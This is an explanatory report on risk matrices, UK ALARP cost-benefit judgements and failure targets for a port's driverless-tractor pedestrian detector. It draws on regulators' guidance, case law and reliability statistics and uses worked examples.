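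Even a consistent matrix is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with members of the British public. Each participant saw one or two flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks or the effects of reducing them. Each level of likelihood in the matrices was five times the one below.

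In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. Average scores ranged only from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. People who saw the matrix with growing cells scored slightly higher than those who saw the text, while scores for the other two matrices did not differ significantly from those for the text.

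The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the scales. Some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Average scores were 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels, although the instructions told both groups that each level was five times the last. Sutherland and her colleagues still found a clear benefit after removing questions such as "how many times more likely is risk A?", because the new labels could have given away the answers.

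*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu about this research, recommends a matrix with both multiplying labels and growing cells. It reports that people using this matrix got 11 of 18 comparisons right instead of 7, and that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used this shape. But nearly all of the improvement came from the labels. In the second experiment, participants averaged 10.9 correct answers with an ordinary matrix that had multiplying labels, and 11.1 with one that also had growing cells. The port already labels its rows with real frequencies, which can give it most of the benefit. Professionals may respond differently, since most of the participants had never used a risk matrix.

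Colour may also distort decisions. In randomised experiments, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023, *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*) found some evidence that people prefer a measure that moves a risk into a different colour, even when another measure would do more good. They called the evidence preliminary because the effect did not appear consistently across levels of impact. The leaflet advises against colour whenever the aim is to inform rather than persuade, which is firm advice given such inconsistent evidence. A simpler precaution is to compare proposed safety measures by the expected deaths each prevents, without looking at the colours.

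The people who fill in a matrix often disagree too. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure and travel. Assessors rated the same hazard vastly differently, and their ratings still varied widely after they had time to learn and reflect. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state.

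Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, is more hopeful. He expects independent teams to rank risks similarly if they define the risks, likelihoods and consequences well, but he offers no test of this. The port can easily test it by asking two teams to rate the same ten accidents independently. If their ratings often differ by more than one band, the port needs better definitions or better evidence before it relies on the classes.

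### Changing the class without changing the risk

An assessor can also lower an accident's class through choices that look like ordinary record-keeping. Some do this deliberately to avoid scrutiny or expense, but it can happen without dishonesty.

A risk matrix can mislead when an assessor splits one accident into several entries, because each entry has a lower frequency even though the workers face the same danger. The port's fatal tractor strike has a frequency of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, which is unacceptable. If the assessor enters it separately for each of five lanes, every entry has a frequency of once in 250 years, and all five are tolerable if ALARP. If he enters it separately for each of the 20 tractors, every entry has a frequency of once in 1,000 years.

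A group of entries with nearly identical descriptions, causes and safeguards suggests that one risk has been split. The port can check by adding up their frequencies and classifying the total. If it has a good reason to keep the entries separate, it must also divide the limit among them. The limit of 0.005 a year for the whole accident type then becomes 0.00025 for each tractor, and each tractor's frequency of 0.001 is four times that limit, just as the total was four times the limit for the whole type.

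Another way is to record a milder outcome. Talbot advises rating the worst credible outcome rather than the worst possible one, and says that death from slipping on a wet floor is not particularly credible. That may be sensible for a wet floor, but assessors have plenty of room to choose what counts as credible. Suppose the port expects a gas leak once in 25,000 years. Half of such leaks would kill 60 people, and the rest would seriously injure one. An assessor who picks the injury as the credible outcome puts the leak in the broadly acceptable class. But the fatal leak alone, expected once in 50,000 years, belongs in the tolerable class and so needs an ALARP judgement.

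Talbot also suggests separate entries for a minor injury, a major injury and a death from the same slip. This keeps the fatal outcome visible, as long as each entry has its own frequency and the frequencies add up to the accident's total frequency. If a severe hazard is listed with only a mild outcome, a reviewer should ask how the fatal cases were accounted for.

The simplest way to make a risk look tolerable is to move an estimate by one band. The tractor strike would become tolerable if its estimated frequency fell from 0.02 a year to just below 0.005. This roughly fourfold reduction is well within the tenfold error that HSE warns of, so an assessor could choose the lower figure without knowingly writing anything false.

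The reward for doing so can be large. In ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, scores for severity, exposure and controllability determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Krisper says that in a borderline case, lowering one score can change level D to level C, which halves the effort of developing the product. The wording of the exposure levels makes it easy to justify a lower score. One level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that arises six times a year could go in either.

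Estimates that cluster just below a boundary are a warning sign, as are estimates that drop from one draft to the next without new evidence. The port can ask assessors to write down a number and their reasons before they see which class the number falls into. If an estimate's error bars cross a boundary, the port should use the higher class until it has better evidence.

### Repairing or replacing the matrix

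Talbot argues that matrices are useful as long as people do not use them alone. In Talbot's view, a matrix gets a group discussing the same accidents, keeps a workshop on track, and picks out the risks that need attention first. For these purposes, it matters little whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* similarly recommends treating red and green as aids to a decision rather than as clear-cut rules. Cox asks for caution rather than abolition, and wants people to explain the judgements built into their matrices.

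This defence deals well with poor resolution, since the group can discuss accidents that share a class. But a busy group may never discuss accidents that the matrix wrongly puts in the lowest class. When the port uses its matrix for screening, it should therefore spend some time checking that class by multiplying out the estimates and looking for split entries and missing outcomes.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a partial fix, which is to make the severity categories overlap. Their example for Sydney uses daily rainfall above 100 mm, above 150 mm and above 200 mm. The forecaster estimates a probability for each category, and the service issues the highest warning level among the resulting matrix cells.

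Overlapping categories can prevent a risk matrix from missing a dangerous forecast. Suppose a matrix gives a warning only when a category has a probability of at least 10%, and moderate, severe and extreme rain are separate categories with a probability of 9% each. The matrix gives no warning, despite a 27% chance of rain that is at least moderate. Yet it does give a warning for a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If the moderate category also includes severe and extreme rain, its probability in the first forecast is 27%, so that forecast gets a warning too.

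The port could do the same by relabelling its columns "one or more deaths", "two or more" and "11 or more", as on an F-N curve. An assessor could then no longer hide part of an accident's frequency by spreading its outcomes across columns, but could still split that frequency by lane or by tractor.

Taggart and Wilke also designed a scoring system that rewards honest estimates. At a threshold of 20%, a forecaster who says the probability is at least 20% gets a penalty of 0.2 if the event does not happen. One who says it is below 20% gets a penalty of 0.8 if it does. For someone who believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalties are:

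- for saying "at least 20%": 0.2 × (1 − *q*)
- for saying "below 20%": 0.8 × *q*

The two expected penalties are equal when *q* is 20%. Above that, "at least 20%" has the lower one, and below it the other answer does, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Taggart and Wilke tested the scores on six invented forecasters and illustrated the method with a tropical cyclone. The approach works only for events that happen often enough to score, so the port could use it for predictions about emergency braking, but not for a gas leak expected once in 25,000 years.

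Krisper would rather drop the matrix and calculate with quantities throughout. *The Trouble with Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) rejects the usual excuse that there are too few data for this, and argues that experts are more useful when they help build a quantitative model than when they fill in a table. In Krisper's version, assessors give each input a range instead of a band. A computer draws a random value from each range and calculates the resulting loss, then repeats this thousands of times to show how likely each level of loss is.

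The tractor strike is simple enough to calculate directly. Suppose the port is 90% sure that the true frequency lies within a factor of ten of 0.02 a year, and that its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the frequency is above the limit of 0.005 is then about 84%. The average is about 0.053 deaths a year, over twice the middle estimate, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

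These figures depend heavily on the assumed range. If the port is 90% sure of its estimate only to within a factor of 100, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 69%, but the average rises to about one death a year. Krisper accepts that numerical methods, like the matrix, can miss an important factor, and that feedback on rare accidents arrives just as late. With numerical methods, though, a reviewer can see the assumed range and challenge it, whereas the matrix puts the tractor strike in the same cell in both cases.

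## Judging whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable

Once the port has placed an accident in the middle band, the law requires it to adopt every further measure except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. The risk is ALARP when only those measures are left.

### The test and who has to prove it

In *Edwards*, the 1949 case about the mine road, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", so an employer need not take every precaution that is physically possible. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight should be given to cost. HSE says it is obvious that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and that spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

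Under *Edwards*, an employer must adopt a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth adopting only if its benefits exceed its costs.

In a prosecution under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the employer must also show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Green (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, notes that the Act's wording leaves open whether an employer must only produce some evidence of this or must actually persuade the court. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal decided that the employer must persuade the court. It reasoned that an employer who enters a regulated field accepts its controls, and that the employer is the one who knows the relevant facts. A later case, *AH Ltd*, reopened the question,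 but the subtitle of Green's commentary on it, "As You Were", suggests that the law did not change.

The prosecution still has to prove the rest of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including that the employer owed the duty and fell short of the safety standard. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put the whole burden of proof on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that employers will already have considered what is practicable as part of their duty (UK Parliament, *Health and safety breaches proof*).

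The burden of proof matters most for rare accidents, where there is little evidence. If nobody can tell whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate, the employer has not proved that it is and so should adopt the measure.

### The order of work

HSE expects most ALARP decisions to involve no arithmetic. The port should start with relevant good practice, meaning standards of control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. The usual sources are approved codes of practice and HSE's own guidance. Cost was weighed against risk when these were written, so the port does not have to weigh them again. If it prefers a different measure, it must show that the measure is at least as effective.

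HSE warns its inspectors that common practice is not necessarily good practice, because a whole industry may be doing too little. A few companies may also do more than the law requires, perhaps because of an agreement with their staff. Inspectors should not impose that higher standard on other companies until HSE has evaluated it.

Good practice for a new technology, such as software that looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds, may not exist or may cover only some of the risks. The port should then follow whatever good practice there is and look for further measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for major chemical sites and reduced this to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

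The answers to the first question should begin with ways of removing the hazard altogether. British regulations require employers to eliminate a hazard if they can and to control it only if they cannot, as the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), explains in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025). The port's list might run as follows, from the most to the least dependable:

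1. Fence off the tractors' lanes so that nobody on foot can enter them.
2. Lower the tractors' speed, so that a strike is less likely to kill.
3. Fit each tractor with a laser scanner that can trigger the brakes without the detector.
4. Limit who may enter the yard and where they may cross.
5. Train the workers and give them high-visibility clothing.

Fences come first because they protect people who are tired, distracted or new to the site, while training depends on everyone remembering it.

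The port then looks for a good reason to leave out each measure. Common sense is often enough to decide. The port must adopt a cheap measure that removes much of the risk, but it can leave out a very expensive one that removes hardly any. Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro, told ORR that it had considered re-engineering its escalators and found the cost grossly disproportionate, since most accidents on them were minor. It paid instead for an education programme aimed at passengers with luggage, vulnerable people and people who had been drinking.

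Being short of money does not entitle an employer to refuse a safety measure. HSE ignores a business's size and finances when it judges what is reasonably practicable. Otherwise, a struggling port could lawfully run a more dangerous yard than a rich one.

### The calculation

If good practice and judgement do not settle the matter, the port can put a price on both sides. It must adopt a measure unless

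cost > disproportion factor × deaths averted × value of preventing a death

The costs and the deaths must cover the same period, usually the life of the equipment.

The value of preventing a death largely reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million for a change that prevents one death on average. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. The railways' figure for 2024 was £2,467,000, but RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* reports that the industry's safety body has since revised it.

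The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit a safety measure can have before its cost counts as grossly disproportionate. No court has set a value for it, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE does offer rules of thumb, which began with its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, and other organisations have adopted their own. The consultancy Arup collected several of these for ORR's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions*.

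| Who uses it | Where it applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, at the Sizewell B inquiry | Workers | Up to 3 |
| | Public, low risk | 2 |
| | Public, high risk | 10 |
| HSE's major-hazard inspectors | Near the broadly acceptable region | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| | At the edge of the unacceptable region | At least 10 |
| Transport for London and ScotRail | Railway safety measures | 3 |
| A Canadian railway | Railway safety measures | 3 to 8 |
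| A British energy company | Rises with individual risk | 1 to 100 |

Ireland's railway operator gives no factor but builds a similar preference into the value it assigns to a death. It triples the value if the railway had the main duty of care and halves it if the victim was acting illegally.

The port may count the costs of installing, running and maintaining a measure, of training people to use it, and of any output lost because of it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* rules out "gold plating", such as pricing a deluxe model when a basic one would do. If the port includes the cost of closing the yard to fit the equipment, it should show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the result.

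The port should subtract any savings from the cost rather than add them to the safety benefit. Arup found that Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway, was adding them to the benefit in its tool for level crossings. Suppose a measure costs £2 million, saves £500,000 in maintenance and prevents harm worth £400,000. Subtracting the savings from the cost gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of £1.5 million to £400,000, or 3.75. Adding them to the benefit gives £2 million to £900,000, or about 2.2. If the port can refuse a measure only when the ratio is above 3, it could refuse this one under the first method but not the second. Network Rail has since built a new tool that is closer to the industry's guidance.

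### Working it through for the port

The port's matrix classes the fatal tractor strike as unacceptable, and no cost-benefit calculation can justify an unacceptable risk. To see how the calculation works, suppose the port had allocated 0.025 deaths a year, half the workers' risk limit, to the tractors. The strike's risk of 0.02 deaths a year would then be tolerable if it were ALARP.

The port is considering laser scanners for all 20 tractors, at a total cost of £800,000 over ten years. A scanner misses 1 demand in 100, and for now the port assumes that it fails independently of the detector. The two together would then miss one person in a million, and deaths would fall from 0.02 to 0.0002 a year. With an illustrative value of £2 million per death:

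- deaths averted in ten years = 10 × (0.02 − 0.0002) = 0.198
- value of the deaths averted = 0.198 × £2 million = £396,000
- cost ÷ value = £800,000 ÷ £396,000 = 2.02

The scanners fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because they cost twice what they are worth. With a factor of 3, the port must fit them, because it could refuse only if they cost more than £1,188,000. The port could not defend a lower factor, because each worker's yearly risk of 4 in 10,000 is not far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, at which HSE's major-hazard inspectors use a factor of at least 10.

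The port also considers fencing the lanes off completely, which would cost £5 million and prevent every strike.

| Measure | Deaths averted in ten years | Value | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners, starting from today | 0.198 | £396,000 | 2 |
| Fences, starting from today | 0.2 | £400,000 | 12.5 |
| Fences, once scanners are in place | 0.002 | £4,000 | 1,250 |

With the scanners in place, the port may refuse the fences on any factor in HSE's guidance.

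If an accepted standard for driverless tractors already required scanners, using them would be good practice, and HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against good practice. The port could leave them out only by showing unequivocally that something else was at least as effective. The same would apply to fences if good practice for container yards required them at particular crossings.

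HSE's note for its major-hazard inspectors still gives the value of preventing a death as about £1 million. If the port used that figure, the scanners' ratio would rise to 4, and the port could wrongly refuse them if it applied a factor of 3. With HSE's current value, the ratio is 1.8. The port should also count injuries. The scanners would prevent about 0.8 non-fatal strikes in ten years. Valuing each at a tenth of a death adds £158,400 to the benefit and lowers the ratio to 1.4.

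Discounting matters less here. HSE allows employers to discount future benefits by at most 1.5% a year, while they discount future costs by at least 3.5%. Discounting at 1.5% reduces the £396,000 to about £365,000.

The estimated frequency of strikes matters far more, since it could be wrong by a factor of ten. HSE's checklist says that if the inputs could be wrong by some factor, the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed the disproportion factor by at least that factor to be a compelling reason to refuse a measure. With a disproportion factor of 3 and a tenfold uncertainty, the port would need a ratio above 30. At today's level of risk, the fences' ratio is 12.5, which is too low for a confident refusal. The port can refuse them only because the scanners would already have reduced the risk, so its case against fences depends on the scanners working as well as it assumed.

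The port could also abuse the order in which it considers measures. Suppose a £150,000 gate at the busiest crossing would halve the deaths. If the port fitted the gate first, the scanners would avert only 0.099 deaths, worth £198,000, and their ratio would be 4. The port could then use a factor of 3 to reject the scanners, although they would have protected people far better than the gate. HSE prevents this by asking employers to compare every option with the present situation, and to choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. But this does not help if the port fitted the gate years ago, because the gate is then part of the present situation.

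Another mistake is to compare the cost for the whole fleet with the benefit from one vehicle. One scanner costs £40,000 and prevents harm worth £19,800, so the ratio is still about 2. Dividing the fleet's total cost of £800,000 by £19,800 would give a ratio of about 40, which a company could use as an excuse for not buying the scanners. In its internal guidance, *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022), ORR tells inspectors to judge precautions for each piece of equipment, however many similar ones a company owns.

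A measure can also create new risks. If the port built a footbridge over the lanes, workers might fall from it. HSE treats a fall as a different hazard, which the port must control separately. If the bridge would be more dangerous than the crossing it replaced, even with both properly controlled, the port should not build it.

### Objections to the calculation

Since nobody has defined "gross", two honest assessors can reach opposite answers. If the scanners cost £2 million, their ratio of cost to benefit would be about 5, so the port could refuse them with a factor of 3 but not with a factor of 10. Arup found that Network Rail had no clear view of which factors to use, except at level crossings. HSE defends the lack of a formula by saying that each case depends on its circumstances, and a fixed number would indeed be too crude for both a loose handrail and a chemical works. But a company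 can choose its factor before it sees the costs, and give its reasons. If the decision depends on which plausible factor is used, the port should fit the scanners, because the port has to prove gross disproportion.

Another objection is that the factor wastes money. The scanners cost about £4 million for each death they avert, and a hospital or road authority might save two lives with that sum. That objection would be strong if one public budget paid for everything, but if the port did not buy scanners, the money would probably go to its owners or customers. The port also creates the danger and profits from it, while the workers bear the risk. HSE adds that a bias towards safety partly compensates for errors in the estimates.

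Small probabilities are more troublesome, because multiplying by them can make preventing even a disaster seem worth little money. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. The explosion's frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using values from 2003, HSE calculates that eliminating the explosion is worth £9,283. Even if this is multiplied by 10, the company need spend only about £93,000.

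If the frequency is right, this is less callous than it looks. The chance of an explosion during the plant's life is 1 in 4,000. If 4,000 such plants each spent £93,000, they would spend about £370 million in total to prevent one explosion. That money could prevent far more than 20 deaths elsewhere.

The weak point is the frequency. No plant runs for 100,000 years, so the figure comes from a model, and if the model is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the answer. The example also leaves out the company's own losses. If an explosion would destroy a plant worth a hypothetical £400 million, the expected loss over 25 years is £100,000, more than the whole £93,000. HSE's guidance partly addresses both problems. Companies following its checklist subtract avoided damage from the cost of a measure. Its major-hazard inspectors take a precautionary approach if there is good reason to expect serious harm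 and the evidence is too uncertain to rule a measure out. ORR similarly suggests giving extra weight to the consequences of rare events whose likelihood is very uncertain.

Some critics suspect that companies use these calculations only to justify doing nothing. An employer who already wants to refuse a measure can pick a low factor, an old value for a death and an optimistic frequency, and each choice will look technical. HSE therefore says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot make an ALARP case on its own, override a statutory duty or excuse clearly poor engineering.

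There is a little evidence of how companies behave in practice. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) describes how Network Rail used its new tool on recommendations from three accident reports. Network Rail refused to alter existing train protection equipment after a collision at Salisbury, partly because the change would not have dealt with the slippery rails that the investigation identified. It agreed to improve the control of trackside vegetation after a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but the tool did not always favour inaction. ORR's 2025 review found that rail companies worry about their reputation and are more likely to pay for expensive measures if an accident could kill many people.

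### Other rules for accepting a risk

EU rules for medical devices exclude cost from the test. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these devices' risks, lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, within the law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires them to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. A manufacturer therefore cannot omit an alarm because of its cost, though it may omit one that would distract surgeons.

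Under a rule like this, the port could not reject the fences on the grounds that they cost £5 million. It would have to argue that they made the yard less useful or created other dangers. The rule removes the temptation to adjust a calculation, but it doesn't make clear when to stop, since a manufacturer can nearly always add one more safeguard. People still tend to bring cost in indirectly, by arguing about what is possible or what the state of the art requires.

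Railways have a rule that avoids putting a price on life. Its French version requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system it replaces. Under British rail law, comparison with a similar existing system is one of three ways a company can justify a planned significant change to the main line. The others are following codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly.

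Suppose tractors with human drivers had killed 0.03 people a year in the same yard. Driverless tractors, at 0.02, would pass the French rule without scanners. ALARP would be stricter, because the port would still have to fit any scanner whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. If the human drivers had killed only 0.01 people a year, the driverless tractors would fail the French rule, even if every further improvement was too expensive to be reasonably practicable.

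The comparison is easy to explain, and it prevents new technology from making people worse off on average. Like HSE's limits, though, it carries forward whatever risk people used to bear. An overall comparison can also hide a trade between risks to different people, if the new tractors hit fewer drivers' mates but more cleaners. ORR says that British law does not let a company offset one risk against another, because the company must control each of them. The port would still need evidence of how often its new tractors kill people.

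The European Commission once challenged the British test in court. A 1989 EU directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and lets countries limit that responsibility only for exceptional or unforeseeable events. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" created a much wider exception because it let employers consider cost. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive does not impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached it. The test stayed in place, but the Court did not endorse any method of weighing money against lives.

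### How the test applies to AI

Britain has no separate rule for AI at work. HSE says in its 2026 statement on AI that the 1974 Act applies whatever the technology, because the Act sets goals without prescribing how to meet them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk, including the risk from cyber attacks, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE had described the law in the same terms in December 2025, and the newer statement adds plans for 2026/27, including guidance on how the regulations apply to AI. HSE hopes employers will come to manage AI risks like any others as benchmarks develop.

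The port may therefore use a learned detector, but doing so doesn't justify a lower standard. If there is no recognised good practice for such detectors, the port has to work from first principles. It must still follow existing good practice for yard vehicles, since a driverless tractor can crush somebody just as an ordinary one can.

The same test can require an employer to adopt AI. HSE's major-hazard inspectors expect companies to use new safety technology unless they can unequivocally demonstrate gross disproportion. If pedestrian detectors became cheap and dependable, a port with human drivers might have to fit them too. HSE's statement does not specify how dependable a detector must be or what evidence would be enough to show it, so the port has to work out its own target from the limits on risk.

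## Setting a failure target and working out how much testing it needs

The port works backwards from the number of deaths its limits allow to how reliable its detector must be. Engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and the failures that could cause it, alone or together, below. If the accident requires several independent failures together, they multiply the probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

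### From the accident to the component

A tractor kills a worker if somebody is in its path, it doesn't stop, and the strike is fatal. The port has 1,000 demands a year, and one strike in five kills. Suppose, as in the ALARP calculation, that the port gives the tractors half of its workers' risk limit, which is 0.025 deaths a year. Then:

- 1,000 × P(tractor does not stop) × 1/5 = 0.025
- P(tractor does not stop) = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

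The tractor will not stop if the detector misses the person, or if the detector works but the brakes or their control computer fails. The probabilities of these failures must add up to no more than 1 in 8,000. If the port allows 1 in 40,000 for the brakes and the computer, that leaves 1 in 10,000 for the detector.

That target depends on the port's earlier choices. If the port had divided the limit into ten equal shares, the whole chain from the detector to the brakes would get only 1 in 40,000. Meeting the detector's target also only keeps the tractors out of the unacceptable region. The port would still have to fit the laser scanners, because their cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

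A failure target needs a suitable unit as well as a number. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a probability of failure on demand for a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. A failure rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls a dangerous process. For flight controls, a rate per flight may be better, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. The port's detector runs continuously, but a miss matters only when somebody is in the way, so the port uses the probability of failure on demand.

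### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
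| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The two columns agree for a function that has to act about once every 10,000 hours, or a little less than once a year. In IEC 61508, a function that has to act more often than once a year belongs in the hourly column. Each tractor's detector belongs there because it faces 50 demands a year, one for every 100 hours of driving. If it misses 1 person in 10,000, it fails dangerously once in a million hours, which is just inside SIL 1. Using the wrong column would put the same detector in SIL 3, on the edge of SIL 4. The port should therefore state the number and its unit whenever it quotes a level.

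These figures apply to a whole safety function, and to random failures such as a worn-out part. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes that IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic and sets no explicit numerical requirement for them. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it causes a failure every time certain conditions arise. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so it still makes sense to speak of the probability that software will fail.

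### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known target in civil aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. American guidance asks that such failures be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of an aircraft type. The computer scientist Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, shows how the number follows:

- 100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years = about 10 million flight hours
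- 10 subsystems × 10 potentially catastrophic failures in each = 100 failures
- 1 ÷ (10 million × 100) = 1 in a billion per hour for each failure

If all 100 failures occurred at exactly that rate, the fleet would still have one catastrophe on average, and a 63% chance of at least one. A fleet of 100 is also small. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by the time *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) discussed it. One in a billion is therefore a fairly modest target for a large fleet, even though it sounds extravagant for a single flight.

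DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not require developers to show that their software meets this figure. It assigns software to a level according to the harm a failure could do, and requires more checks at higher levels. It sets 26 objectives for Level D and 71 for Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The standard explains that the available methods of predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results.

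This leaves a gap, because the safety analysis of the aircraft still uses probabilities. In the edition of the standard that Rushby discusses, Level A had nine more objectives than Level C. The failures associated with Level A have to be 10,000 times rarer than those associated with Level C, and it is hard to see how nine objectives could achieve that. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators required a very low probability, accepted that nobody could demonstrate it, and then certified the software on other, insufficient grounds. DO-178C rightly avoids attaching a number that can't be supported. But if an aircraft's risk analysis assumes the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can show that it does, the result of that analysis is unproven too.

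### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the detector misses a person with probability *p* at each demand, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The port wants a detector that is no better than the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)
- *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small

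Turned round, *n* failure-free demands support the claim that *p* is below 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed | Time in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands, no misses | 30 years at the port |
| The same, with one miss | 47,000 demands | 47 years at the port |
| 1 miss in 4 million demands (broadly acceptable) | 12 million demands, no misses | 12,000 years at the port |
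| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, no failures | 340,000 years for one aircraft |

The second row comes from setting the chance of at most one miss, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to 5%. Before testing starts, the port must decide how many misses it will allow. If it plans for 30,000 demands with no misses but would extend the test to 47,000 after seeing one, a detector exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing at either 30,000 or 47,000.

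A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses 1 person in 30,000 is three times better than the port requires, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a miss. A developer who aims only to meet the target will therefore probably fail the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector must be almost 60 times better than the target.

The 95% means that a detector worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If a port tested 100 detectors that were all slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass, even though none met the target. To work out the probability that a passing detector meets the target, the port also needs an estimate of how likely that was before the test.

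An annex to IEC 61508 lists how much testing each SIL needs, and its numbers are ten times Ladkin's. For a SIL 4 function that acts on demand, the annex gives 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, and Ladkin gives 30,000. Both use the same rule, but the annex's figure is based on the strict end of the SIL 4 band, 1 failure in 100,000 demands, and Ladkin's on the lax end, 1 in 10,000.

### Testing faster than real time

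The port cannot reasonably wait 30 years for its evidence. In that time, a detector with a failure rate right at the limit would miss three people on average. The port could instead stage 100 demands a day with dummies on a test track and finish in 300 days. Rushby says such testing is practical for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and mentions a reactor protection system that engineers assessed this way.

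Speeding up tests helps most with systems that seldom have to act. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.1 million years. If it receives one input a month, with the same test time, that falls to 16 days. They warn that the 16-day figure is optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check that each answer is right.

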